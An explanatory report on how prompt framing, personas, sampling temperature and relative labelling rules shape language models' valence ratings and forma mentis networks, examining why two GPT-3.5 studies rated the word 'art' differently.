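# Prompt framing and the valence of concepts in language models

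## What it means for a language model to rate a word

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a number for how positive or negative a word is if asked. Researchers have collected millions of these ratings, partly to save the cost of asking people and partly to look for bias in the models. The answers can depend heavily on how the researcher asks. *Cognitive network science reveals bias in GPT-3, ChatGPT, and GPT-4* (Abramski, Citraro and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, associated the word "art" with positive words. *Cognitive networks highlight differences and similarities in the STEM mindsets* (Haim, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2025) found that "art" came out negative when GPT-3.5 was told to answer as a scientist.

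### The task and its vocabulary

Valence is how positively or negatively a person or model rates a word or concept. It is separate from arousal, the intensity of the feeling. Boredom and terror, for example, are both unpleasant, but only terror is agitating. Both studies of "art" used a common valence scale, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten models to rate how positive each word is from 0 to 3 and, separately, how negative it is from 0 to 3, then subtracted the second rating from the first. This gives a score between −3 and +3. A bland word (0 and 0) and a strongly mixed one (3 and 3) therefore get the same score, much as both might get a 3 on the five-point scale. Kriegmair and Wulff compared the models with human ratings from best–worst scaling, in which people see four words at a time and pick the most positive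 and the least positive. People therefore judge each word only relative to the others shown. A word's human score is the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as least positive.

Free association is an older and looser task than rating words. A person reads a cue word and gives the first words that come to mind, such as "sand" for "beach". In both studies of "art", the researchers combined the two tasks by asking for three associations to each cue word and for ratings of the cue and the associations. They then built a network from the answers. A concept's semantic frame is the set of words directly linked to it in that network.

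A semantic frame is easy to confuse with prompt framing, which is everything in an instruction that sets up a question except the concept itself, including the role, the wording, the scale, the order and the other words on the list. Prompt framing is in place before the model answers, whereas a researcher builds a semantic frame from the answers. One element of prompt framing, the persona, comes up throughout this report. A persona is the character that a prompt tells the model to play, such as a professor of physics.

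### Why researchers gave a human task to models

Psychologists collect word ratings largely for use in experiments. For example, an experimenter who wants to know whether people read unpleasant words more slowly can take a list of unpleasant words from published ratings. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, describe this use and note that such experiments help to test theories of how people process language. Free associations, by contrast, give some idea of which concepts sit close together in a person's memory, because the task supplies almost no context. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, also cite evidence that people's associations correlate with their stable implicit attitudes, the evaluations they hold without necessarily stating them. Ratings add to this evidence. For example,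 a student who rates "maths" as negative and links it to other negative words may be anxious about the subject.

One reason to use models is to save money and effort. The human valence ratings that Kriegmair and Wulff used cover 19,971 English terms and took 1,020 paid raters to produce. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) provides model estimates for 126,397 single words.

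The other reason is a worry about bias. In 2023 Abramski and colleagues feared that students who use chatbots might pick up a dislike of mathematics from them, so they gave the models a task that 159 high-school students had already done and collected at least 159 responses per cue word to match. This approach, which researchers call "machine psychology", treats the model as a participant in an experiment designed for people. Its practical advantage is that answers to the same question are at least comparable on their face, while internal representations differ from one model to the next and have no direct counterpart in people.

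Someone compiling norms uses a model's rating of a word to predict how people would rate it, and can check the prediction against human ratings. Someone looking for bias reads the same number as the model's own evaluation. A close match with human ratings does not show whether that reading is right, because a model could predict human opinion very well without having an opinion of its own.

### How a model produces a rating

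A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To generate writing, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). A prompt is the text this process starts with.

The same machinery yields judgments. To find out whether a sentence is favourable, Jurafsky and Martin suggest giving the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence", then the sentence itself, then "is:", and comparing the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". A rating from 1 to 5 works the same way with five candidates in place of two. What the model computes is therefore

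$$P(\text{rating} \mid \text{instruction, persona, other items, earlier answers, word})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The word is only one of five things to the right of the bar. In the 2023 study two of the others were empty when the model rated a cue word: the prompt named no persona and asked about one cue at a time. In the 2025 study they were full. Haim and colleagues put the persona first and listed ten cue words in a single prompt, with "art" in sixth place. If GPT-3.5 answered in the order of the list, it had already written fifteen associations and twenty ratings by the time it reached the number for "art", and every one of them was part of the text from which it computed that number.

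Rating several words in one chat creates the same dependence by accident, because earlier questions and answers stay in the model's input. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a practical guide to collecting word ratings from models, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) therefore advise sending each word as a new, independent query.

### Temperature, and why repeated runs differ

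Because the program draws the token at random, the same prompt can give a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much room chance has. The model first gives each token $w$ a raw score $z(w)$. At temperature $T$, as the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture defines it, the probability of the token is

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{z(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z(w')/T}}$$

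Dividing by a small $T$ stretches the gaps between the scores, so the likeliest token takes most of the probability. A large $T$ shrinks the gaps. The figures below are invented, but they follow the formula, for a word that a model would most often rate 4:

| Rating | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
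| 5 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.63 | 3.43 |

At temperature 1, two runs of this prompt would give different ratings about two times in three, even with the same model and question. A higher temperature also pushes the five probabilities towards equality, and five equally likely ratings average 3, so a change of temperature alone can make a word look more neutral.

At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token, here a 4. Even at this setting, a commercial service can give different answers to the same prompt. Willison (2025), quoting Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this mainly to varying server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together and so slightly changes the arithmetic.

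Some researchers handle this randomness by running the prompt many times and averaging the answers. If the model's probabilities are available, they can instead compute the weighted average directly, which would be 3.63 in the middle column above. Conde and colleagues collected both the most likely number and the weighted average for thousands of words, and found that the weighted average generally agreed better with human ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff similarly found that the mean of five answers at temperature 1 predicted human ratings better than one answer at temperature 0 for all ten of their models, though the correlation rose by only about 0.03 on average.

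Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, give good reason not to treat 159 runs as 159 respondents. They asked three models 100 times each for associations to 490 cue words, and compared the first answers with those of 100 people per cue. People gave an average of 38.4 different first answers to a cue. At temperature 1, Mistral-7B gave 14.5, Llama-3.1-8B gave 6.8 and Qwen-2.5-32B gave 1.4. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", and so did every run of Qwen. Doubling the temperature raised Qwen's average only to 2.6. GPT-4o's valence ratings of pictures also varied less than people's, though the two correlated at 0.89, according to *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025).

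Close agreement across repeated runs of a prompt shows that the model concentrates its probability on one answer under that prompt. Averaging hundreds of identical queries measures the model's rating under that prompt very precisely, but gives no information about how it would respond to a different one.

### No rating without a prompt

The right-hand side of the formula can never be empty. A model given only the word "art" is much more likely to continue with "gallery" or a comma than with a number from 1 to 5, so it needs an instruction to make a number probable. Chat products usually also put a hidden system prompt before the user's text to set the model's role and tone. Haim and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, so their persona was probably not the first instruction that GPT-3.5 received.

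One could try to average the prompt away. If $c$ stands for everything to the right of the bar except the word, then

$$P(\text{rating} \mid \text{word}) = \sum_c P(\text{rating} \mid c, \text{word})\,P(c \mid \text{word})$$

This is mathematically correct, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each prompt, including those for the scientist, the poet, and no role. Different weights give a different "prompt-free" rating.

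Only some changes of prompt ought to change a model's rating. A model that rates "steak" lower when told to answer as a vegetarian is following its instructions. Replacing "rate" with "score", or moving a word from third to seventh place in a list, should make no difference. Other cases are harder to judge. Kriegmair and Wulff asked how positive the word is, while Abramski and colleagues asked for a rating "according to the sentiment the word inspires in you". The two questions are similar, but a surgeon might well answer them differently for "blood". The scientist persona is also a difficult case. Being a vegetarian implies something about one's view of steak, but being a scientist doesn't imply a low opinion of art, so the negative result for GPT-3.5 needs an explanation.

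### A shift, a crossing and a change of rank

Reports that a rating "changed" often run together three different events. The score may move. It may cross the midpoint of the scale, so that a word on the positive side lands on the negative side. Or the word may change its rank relative to other words. A made-up example with four words shows how these come apart:

| Word | Original prompt | All scores fall by 0.6 | Only "art" falls, by 1.0 | Only "art" rises, by 1.3 |
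|---|---|---|---|---|
| holiday | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| art | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| tax | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| war | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

When the new prompt lowers all the scores together, "art" crosses the midpoint but the order of the words stays the same. The model is giving lower scores in general, so the crossing is not evidence of a change specific to "art". When only the score for "art" falls, it crosses the midpoint and also drops below the score for "tax". When only the score for "art" rises, it overtakes the score for "holiday" without crossing the midpoint. Crossing the midpoint is also a poor guide to the size of a change, since a fall from 3.1 to 2.9 crosses it but a much larger fall from 4.8 to 3.2 does not.

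A language model's ratings can differ from people's while putting words in nearly the same order. In *Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025), people gave slow verbs such as "creep", in their literal sense, an average valence of 4.56, while an OpenAI model gave them 3.14. The rank correlation between the human and model ratings was still 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order.

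Kriegmair and Wulff offer a way to separate the two effects in bulk. They split each rating into parts:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

$\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is the part of word $i$'s rating that all the models share, $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s general tendency to rate high or low, $\iota_{ij}$ is how far that model departs from the others on that particular word, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is the noise of run $k$. The offset $\beta_j$ moves all of a model's scores equally, so it cannot reorder them. Only $\iota_{ij}$ can make a model consistently order the words differently from the others. For valence, it accounted for 4.8% of the variation, the smallest share among the fourteen kinds of rating studied. The study compared models under fixed prompts, but the same equation could describe one model under many prompts, with $j$ standing for the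 prompt. Even if $\iota_{ij}$ accounted for only a small share of the overall variation there, the rating of a single word such as "art" could still change a lot.

Both research teams labelled a word positive or negative by comparing its ratings with those of the other words in the same data. In their dispute over "art", how "art" ranks among those words therefore matters more than whether its ratings fall above or below the midpoint of the rating scale.

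## How ratings become a verdict of positive or negative

Both studies of "art" borrowed their method from research on people. In *Forma mentis networks quantify crucial differences in STEM perception*, Stella, de Nigris and colleagues (2019) compared how Italian high-school students and working researchers see the sciences. The study collected free associations and valence ratings and combined them in a forma mentis network, from the Latin for "mindset". Later papers call this a behavioural forma mentis network, to distinguish it from networks extracted from written texts.

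### From cue words to a network

The 159 students and 59 researchers each responded to 50 cue words. Ten cues were the same for everyone, including "physics", "school" and "art", which served as a comparison from outside the sciences. The other 40 were a random selection from a pool of 390. Participants typed three associations for each cue, took a short break, and then rated every cue and every one of their own associations from 1 to 5. They could leave the rating blank if they felt neutral about a word.

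To build the network, Stella and colleagues merged different forms of the same word, such as "muscle" and "muscles". They then linked each cue to each of its associations, but did not link the associations to one another. A student who answers "art" with "painting", "museum" and "colour" adds three links, all to "art". In the network built from a whole group's answers, the words linked directly to "art" make up its semantic frame.

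A cue has one rating from each participant who rated it, and an association has one from each participant who came up with it and rated it. The researchers convert each word's ratings into a single valence label of positive, neutral or negative. They then count the labels in a concept's semantic frame, and the most common one is the concept's valence aura. The label of "art" comes from the ratings of "art" itself, while its aura comes from the ratings of words such as "museum".

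Abramski et al. and Haim et al. used the same scheme with GPT-3.5 in place of the participants. The main difference is that the model wrote its associations and rated them in the same answer instead of rating them in a separate stage.

### The rule for groups

To label a word, Stella and colleagues compared its ratings with all the other ratings from the same group, using the Kruskal-Wallis test. The test ignores the size of the gaps between ratings and uses only their order. It sorts all $N$ ratings from lowest to highest and numbers them from 1 to $N$. Equal ratings share the average of the ranks they occupy. The test statistic is

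$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)} \sum_{g} n_g \left(\bar{R}_g - \frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2$$

There are two groups $g$ here, the word's own ratings and everything else. $n_g$ is the number of ratings in a group and $\bar{R}_g$ is their average rank. Five-point scales produce a great many ties, so the analyst also divides $H$ by

$$1 - \frac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{N^3 - N}$$

where $t$ is the number of ratings that share a given value. With two groups, a result above about 2.71 means $p < 0.1$, the significance level that Stella and colleagues chose. If a word passes this threshold and its ratings are lower than the rest, it gets a negative label. If they are higher, it gets a positive one. All remaining words are neutral.

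The midpoint of the scale does not appear anywhere in this rule. Suppose that "art" gets 20 ratings, all of them 4, and that the other words get 120 ratings of 5 and 60 of 4. (These numbers are invented.) The 80 fours share ranks 1 to 80, so each has a rank of 40.5. The 120 fives share ranks 81 to 200, so each has a rank of 140.5. The average rank is therefore 40.5 for "art" and about 107.2 for the other words, and

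$$H = \frac{12}{200 \times 201}\left[20\,(40.5 - 100.5)^2 + 180\,(107.2 - 100.5)^2\right] \approx 23.9$$

The tie correction of 0.72 raises the statistic to about 33.2, which gives a $p$ of about $10^{-8}$. The rule therefore labels "art" negative with very high confidence, although "art" received only favourable ratings.

Some variations on the example show what else the label depends on:

| Ratings of "art" | Ratings of the other words | Corrected statistic | Label of "art" |
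|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fours | 120 fives, 60 fours | 33.2 | negative |
| 20 fours | 120 threes, 60 fours | 33.2 | positive |
| 10 fives, 10 fours | 108 fives, 72 fours | 0.7 | neutral |
| 100 fives, 100 fours | 1,080 fives, 720 fours | 7.4 | negative |

Replacing the 120 fives with threes changes the label of "art" from negative to positive, even though its own ratings stay the same. The other ratings include those of the associations, which the model produces, so a new prompt could change the label of "art" by changing what the model writes about chemistry.

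The last two rows contain the same proportions of fours and fives. "Art" averages 4.5 and the other words average 4.6. With 20 ratings of "art" this difference is not statistically significant, but with 200 it is, and "art" gets a negative label. In research on people, the number of willing participants limits the sample, but a researcher can run a prompt as often as the budget allows, and enough runs will make almost any consistent difference significant.

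The threshold of 0.1 is also lenient. Abramski and colleagues kept it to detect more departures from neutrality in a fairly small sample. As a result, roughly one in ten words whose ratings do not really differ from the rest will be labelled positive or negative by chance. The students' network in the 2019 study contained 4,483 words, though many of them had very few ratings.

The papers also differ on what "lower than the rest" means. Stella and colleagues describe a comparison of medians, while Gariboldi, Franchino and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts*, use means to decide the direction. The choice can change the verdict for a word that divides opinion. Suppose "art" gets 14 fives and 6 ones, and the other words get 180 fours. The test is highly significant, with a corrected statistic of 31.8. "Art" is then positive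 if medians decide the direction (5 against 4 for the other words) but negative if means do (3.8 against 4).

Labels are also awkward for comparing models, because each label is relative to the model's own ratings. Abramski and colleagues found that four of the ten cue words had positive labels for ChatGPT and none did for GPT-3. ChatGPT may have given the cues higher ratings than GPT-3 did, or it may have rated them about the same, but higher relative to its own associations. Average ratings can settle this where the authors report them. "Math", for instance, averaged 1.8 for GPT-3 and 2.0 for ChatGPT, so its negative label matches a rating below the midpoint.

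Stella and colleagues checked their ratings against independent norms and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.51 for the students and 0.38 for the researchers. These correlations support the order the ratings give the words, but they don't help determine where in that order "negative" should begin.

### The rule for individuals

One person rates most words only once, which leaves very little to test. Ciringione, Franchino and colleagues (2025), in *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students*, built a separate network for each student and for each of several hundred students that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o simulated. They labelled words using the lower and upper quartiles of each participant's ratings, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters. A word is negative if its rating is below the lower quartile or equal to the lowest rating in the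 data, positive if its rating is above the upper quartile or equal to the highest, and neutral otherwise. If a word had several ratings, they used the median.

This rule has the same property as the group rule. Each participant in the study rated up to 160 words (40 cues and 120 associations). If a participant gives 130 words a 5 and the other 30, including "art", a 4, both quartiles are 5. "Art" and the other 29 words rated 4 fall below the lower quartile, so they are negative even though the participant rated them favourably. The 130 words rated 5 are positive because they equal the highest rating, which leaves no neutral words.

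The quartile rule is stricter than the group rule in that it always makes the lowest-rated word negative, however high its rating, whereas every word can be neutral under the Kruskal-Wallis test. The quartile rule fails when a participant rates every word 4, because 4 is then both the lowest and the highest rating.

Ciringione and colleagues credit the rule to Stella and Zaytseva (2020), in *Forma mentis networks map how nursing and engineering students enhance their mindsets*, but that paper's method section describes a simpler one. Six students in Norway marked each word as positive, negative or neutral themselves, and the group's network labelled a word positive or negative only if a clear majority agreed. The Norwegian word for "expect" got two negative votes, three neutral and one positive, so it was labelled neutral. A word that everyone likes a little therefore cannot be labelled negative.

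### When a relative label is fair

Ciringione and colleagues prefer relative labels because people use rating scales differently, and quartiles adjust to each person's own range. Some people avoid the bottom of the scale. Someone who never goes below 3 may use a 3 to express dislike, which a fixed cut-off at the midpoint would record as neutrality.

For the argument to work, the rater's habit has to shift the ratings of all the words up or down together, as the general tendency $\beta_j$ does in Kriegmair and Wulff's equation. The list also has to contain a reasonable mix of things the rater likes and dislikes, so that the middle of their ratings is a fair stand-in for neutrality. If someone likes most of what is on the list, the correction wrongly counts some of the things they like as dislikes. It can be impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether a person avoids low numbers or dislikes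 nothing on the list.

One way to separate them is to add a few words that almost everyone dislikes, such as "torture". A rater who gives "torture" a 1 uses the bottom of the scale, so that rater's 4 for "art" is hard to read as a negative verdict.

The argument also fits the quartile rule better than the group rule. The Kruskal-Wallis comparison pools many people's raw ratings, so it corrects for a habit the whole group shares but not for differences between its members. If the only three students who associate "art" with "museum" are harsh raters, "museum" will look worse than it should. This problem mostly disappears with a single model under a single prompt, because all the ratings come from the same rater. It is still unclear whether the list is balanced, because ten academic subjects and institutions, plus whatever words the model adds, are not obviously a fair sample of good and bad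 things.

### Label and aura

A concept's label and its aura come from different ratings, so they can differ. After a summer project, most of the nursing students in Stella and Zaytseva's study marked "job" as negative but linked it to positive words about careers, pay and learning.

In *Complex networks map test anxiety and wellbeing levels in students and ChatGPT*, Franchino, Gariboldi and colleagues (2026) give a psychological reason for looking at both the label and the aura. Students may play down their stress when someone asks them about it directly. A student might rate "exam" as neutral and still associate it with fear and failure. The aura would then reveal a worry that the label does not show.

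The evidence that auras carry this extra information is weak. Stella and colleagues took the words that students had labelled negative and looked them up in independent norms. Those with a negative aura were more unpleasant than negative words in general ($p = 0.088$) and more arousing ($p = 0.098$), but both p-values are only just below the threshold of 0.1. Positive words showed no comparable difference, and neither did the researchers' data. Labels and auras tend to agree. Among the students, the correlation between a word's label and the average label of its neighbours was 0.385, compared with 0.053 when Stella and colleagues shuffled the links.

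An aura can also be negative because of what a subject deals with, as it probably would be for "medicine". GPT-3 gave "chemistry" a neutral label, but its negative associations included "poison", "pungent" and "acrid", which describe things that chemists handle. Its negative associations for "physics" included "hard" and "complicated", which are closer to an opinion of the subject. Both kinds of word count equally toward an aura, so a negative aura is not enough to show that a model evaluates the concept negatively.

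Auras are also relative, because they are built from relative labels. Abramski and colleagues looked up ChatGPT's associations for "school" in a lexicon of human ratings, and most were rated pleasant and calm. ChatGPT's own labels were more negative, with "algebra" among the negative words. They attribute the gap to perceptions specific to ChatGPT, but the labelling rule alone could produce it, since a word that ChatGPT rated 3 or even 4 could still be labelled negative if it ranked below the rest. We would need the raw ratings to tell which explanation is right.

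The counting rule is a smaller source of ambiguity. Stella and colleagues say a concept has a negative aura when it has more negative than positive neighbours, but they also give a majority rule, in which the most frequent label decides the aura. The two definitions give different results when most neighbours are neutral. Abramski and colleagues report a positive frame for GPT-4's "math", yet their table lists 37% of its words as positive and 53% as neutral, which would make the aura neutral under the majority rule. Their text describes the associations as mostly positive, so the table may have the two figures swapped.

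### Associations that come up only once

Each distinct word usually counts once in an aura, however many people or runs produced it, so a word from one respondent has as much weight as a word from all of them. Analysts therefore have to decide whether to keep rare words. Stella and colleagues built the students' network both with and without them, but kept every association in the researchers' network because there were so few researchers.

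An invented case shows how much can hang on this. Suppose 59 runs produce 177 associations for "art". "Creativity" comes up 59 times, "beauty" 58 times and "expression" 53 times, and all three have positive labels. Seven other words come up once each and nowhere else in the data. Five of them have negative labels and two are neutral. (One rating of 1 can be enough for a negative label if hardly any other word gets a 1.) Gariboldi and colleagues, like Franchino and colleagues and Ciringione and colleagues at the group level, treat any word with fewer than three ratings as neutral, which gives a third way of handling the same data:

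| Treatment of the seven rare words | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Aura of "art" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them with their labels | 3 | 2 | 5 | negative |
| Keep them, but as neutral | 3 | 7 | 0 | neutral |
| Drop them | 3 | 0 | 0 | positive |

In all three rows, 170 of the 177 associations are positive words.

In their 2023 study of "art", Abramski and colleagues kept associations that came up only once and drew them with thinner lines. Haim and colleagues dropped them in their 2025 study. Their groups were also smaller, with about 60 simulated respondents each, compared with at least 159 responses per cue in 2023. If GPT-3.5 gives a word for "art" in one run out of a hundred, that word would have about an 80% chance of entering the semantic frame in the 2023 study. In a 2025 group of 59, where it would have to come up at least twice, its chance would be about 12%.

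## The word "art" in two studies of GPT-3.5

The two findings on "art" come from closely related research. Massimo Stella of the University of Trento is an author of both papers, and both teams built forma mentis networks from GPT-3.5's answers, but their prompts were much less similar.

### One cue per prompt and no persona

Abramski and colleagues gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten cues, one per prompt: "art", "biology", "chemistry", "math", "physics", "school", "science", "scientist", "STEM" and "teacher". A script sent the prompts through OpenAI's API. They collected the ratings of the cues separately from the associations, so a model's associations for "art" could not affect its rating of the word. They discarded answers that repeated the cue word as an association, which happened about 5% of the time. In the journal version, they add that they kept ChatGPT's default settings and assigned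 no persona because they wanted a "neutral" point of view.

The positive finding about "art" is a single sentence, which reports that both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 produced "overwhelmingly positive" semantic frames for "art" and "scientist", in stark contrast to "math". This describes the valence aura of "art", not its valence label.

Other results in the paper contradict the sentence about GPT-3. GPT-3 had no cues with a positive label, and its three negative cues were "math", "school" and "teacher", so its label for "art" must have been neutral. The aura looks neutral too, since 68% of GPT-3's associations for "art" were neutral. Even if all the others were positive, neutral words would outnumber them two to one. "Scientist" has the same problem, with 52% neutral associations. Perhaps the researchers meant that hardly any of the associations were negative. That would fit the percentages and make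 the frame positive under the looser rule, which compares only positive and negative words.

There is no such conflict for GPT-3.5. Four of its ten cues had positive labels, but the text names only "physics" among them, and for "art" it again reports only the frame. Haim and colleagues later summarised the finding by writing that GPT-3.5 "viewed" art positively, which sounds like a rating of the word, but the evidence they cite is a set of positive associations.

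GPT-3.5 itself rated those associations as positive. Abramski and colleagues compared frames with a lexicon of human ratings only for "math", "science", "school" and "teacher", not for "art". They also present no GPT-4 frame for "art", only those for "math", "physics" and "school".

### Ten cues and three kinds of scientist

Haim and colleagues studied how people at different stages of a scientific career see their fields. They collected answers from 177 people in three groups of about 60: trainees (PhD students and other postgraduates), experts working in industry, and academics. They then had GPT-3.5 simulate another 177 people in the same three groups. Their preprint dates from February 2025, and the work appeared in the *Journal of Complex Networks* in 2026.

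The first sentence of each prompt assigned GPT-3.5 a persona, which for trainees was a PhD student or postgraduate working in a STEM field. The rest of the prompt was the same for every group. It listed the cues "physics", "life", "university", "system", "complex", "art", "chemistry", "mathematics", "school" and "biology". GPT-3.5 had to rate each cue, give three associations and rate each association. The personas had no age, gender or cultural background, so all the simulated people in a group started from the same text, and differences between them came from randomness in the model's output.

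The required answer format put each cue's rating before its associations, so GPT-3.5's rating of "art" was already in the text it was continuing when it produced the associations. A low rating could therefore make negative associations more likely, or lower the ratings of neutral ones. If the label and aura of "art" are both negative in this study, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with separate queries.

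People in all three groups saw "art" and "life" as positive but had some negative associations with "chemistry", "school" and "system". GPT-3.5 rated "art" and "life" negatively, a difference Haim and colleagues call striking. Both GPT-3.5 and the human participants framed "mathematics" in neutral or positive terms.

They are less clear about which personas produced the negative view of "art". In their results, they link it to the instruction to act as a "science expert", and in their discussion, to experts and academics. Neither passage mentions trainees, although a PhD student in a STEM field is also a scientist. The general statement that GPT-3.5 rated "art" negatively makes no exception for trainees. If the result held for only two of the three personas, a science role would not be enough to produce it.

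Haim and colleagues also appear to have swapped two of their persona prompts. In the appendix, the prompt for "experts" describes someone with a professorship, a research record and a lab, while the prompt for "academics" describes someone with several years of experience outside academia. Elsewhere they describe their groups as PhD students, academics and industry experts.

The swap may be only an error in the appendix. If it also affected the data, it makes little difference to "art", because both personas are scientists, but it would matter more for comparisons between groups. For instance, Haim and colleagues found that experts had the least densely connected networks both among people (0.36, against 0.42 for academics) and in GPT-3.5's simulations (0.17, against 0.26). They take this as a sign that GPT-3.5 partly reproduced the human pattern. If the simulated experts were really professors,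 the simulated pattern is the reverse of the human one.

### Why "art" stood apart in the network

"Art" was also isolated in all three of GPT-3.5's networks, with no path to any other cue. The human networks had no isolated cues. Haim and colleagues interpret the isolation as a gap in GPT-3.5's ability to connect STEM with other fields.

Two cues are connected when one is an association of the other or when they share an association. For example, "art" and "school" would be connected if enough runs gave "creativity" for both. An isolated word can have entirely positive associations, so the isolation of "art" is not evidence that GPT-3.5 rated it negatively.

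"Chemistry" was also isolated in the trainee and expert networks, despite its obvious links to physics and biology, which were both on the list. The isolation of "art" is therefore not clear evidence of a gap between STEM and other fields. A more general explanation is that GPT-3.5 produced too few different associations for the cues to overlap much. Haim and colleagues also dropped links that occurred only once, which would have removed many of the unusual answers that might have connected "art" to something else.

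The density score they used is the clustering coefficient. For a word $i$ with $k_i$ neighbours, it is

$$C_i = \frac{2L_i}{k_i(k_i - 1)}$$

where $L_i$ is the number of links among those neighbours. The score is 0 if none of the neighbours are linked to each other and 1 if all of them are. The score of a network is the average over its words.

Every link in a forma mentis network joins a cue to one of its associations. Three words can therefore form a triangle only if at least two of them are cues and one of these cues is an association of the other. For example, "physics", "mathematics" and "number" form a triangle if someone answers "physics" with "mathematics" and "number", and "mathematics" with "number". "Art" can't be part of a triangle if no other cue is among its associations, so its clustering coefficient in GPT-3.5's networks must be 0.

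Haim and colleagues compared each network with 500 random networks in which every word kept the same number of links:

| Group | People | Random networks | GPT-3.5 | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Experts | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Academics | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

They conclude that GPT-3.5's networks are closer to random than people's. This is true of the absolute differences, but GPT-3.5's clustering is about four times that of the random networks, while people's is only two to two and a half times. They also give inconsistent results for GPT-3.5's expert network, with a p-value of 0.004 in one place and above 0.05 in another.

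The lower clustering does show that GPT-3.5 answered a cue with another cue less often than people did. The prompt may be partly responsible. It listed all ten cues at once, each with its own line to fill in, which could have made the model less likely to give "mathematics" as an association for "physics". Sending the cues one at a time would test this.

### How the two studies differ

The studies asked about the same word and, at least in name, the same model. Almost every other part of the procedure changed:

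| | Abramski and colleagues | Haim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | None | PhD student, professor or scientist in industry |
| Cues per prompt | One | Ten |
| Cues in both studies | "art", "biology", "chemistry", "math", "physics", "school" | The same six, with "mathematics" for "math" |
| Other cues | "science", "scientist", "STEM", "teacher" | "complex", "life", "system", "university" |
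| Rating of the cue | Collected separately | In the same answer, before the associations |
| Basis for rating associations | The sentiment the word inspires "in you" | How "you perceive" the word |
| Access to the model | API | ChatGPT website |
| Model | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no later than May 2023 | GPT-3.5, no later than February 2025 |
| Sample | At least 159 responses per cue | 177 simulated people, about 60 per persona |
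| Associations given only once | Kept | Dropped |
| Labels | Relative to the other ratings | Relative to the other ratings |

Some of these differences can affect only part of the result. For example, dropping rare associations can change the aura of "art" but not the model's ratings of "art" itself. The persona, the list and the model version can affect the whole result.

The model may have changed more than its name shows. Abramski and colleagues warn that OpenAI's models are commercial products that other researchers cannot fully reproduce, and that the public versions are not guaranteed to stay the same. The website is another complication, because simulated people are independent of one another only if each has a new chat.

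The comparison in the one row that is the same in both columns can still give different results, because the rest of the data changed. The 2023 data included "math", which GPT-3.5 rated low and linked to words such as "stressful" and "dreadful". These low ratings made it easier for other words to come out positive. In the 2025 data, mathematics was neutral or positive for GPT-3.5, which would make it harder for "art" to come out positive. However, Haim and colleagues found more negative associations in GPT-3.5's answers than in people's, so the ratings in their data were not uniformly high.

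The papers do not give enough detail to work out the size of this effect. Neither reports the average rating of "art". Abramski and colleagues describe their ratings as having a heavy left tail, which would mean that most were high and a few were very low. But they report positive skewness values, which by their own formula put the mean above the median and usually indicate the opposite.

Without that average, a negative label could mean very little, even in groups this small. In a persona group of 59 simulated people, each person gives 40 ratings (ten for the cues and thirty for the associations). Suppose every rating is a 4 or a 5. If "art" gets 29 fives and 30 fours, its average is 4.49. If 60% of the other 2,301 ratings are fives, their average is 4.60. The test statistic is then about 2.8, just above the threshold of 2.71, so "art" gets a negative label. The actual ratings may have been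 much lower, but a reader cannot tell from the label alone.

### Did the science role lower "art"?

Haim and colleagues suggest that telling GPT-3.5 to answer as a scientist may have biased it towards neutral ratings for STEM concepts and negative ratings for unrelated ones. They contrast their result with the positive one from 2023 and suggest that the context of the prompt plays a critical role.

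This is a reasonable guess. The role comes first in the prompt, and of the differences, it has the most obvious connection to how a model might rate art relative to science. The role would also explain why the two negative words they single out, "art" and "life", are both outside the STEM subjects.

"Life" is an awkward example, though, because biology studies it and there is no stereotype of scientists disliking it. "School" and "university" are not STEM concepts either, but Haim and colleagues do not report a similar contrast with people for them. Two words, one a poor fit, are not much evidence for a general rule about how GPT-3.5 treats concepts outside science.

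The human participants were real scientists, and they rated "art" positively. If the scientist role lowered GPT-3.5's rating, the model was not accurately predicting what scientists think. It may have picked up a caricature from its training data, in which scientists care only about science. Or it may have associated the role with detachment and given "art" and "life" a neutral 3, which the relative rule can still label negative.

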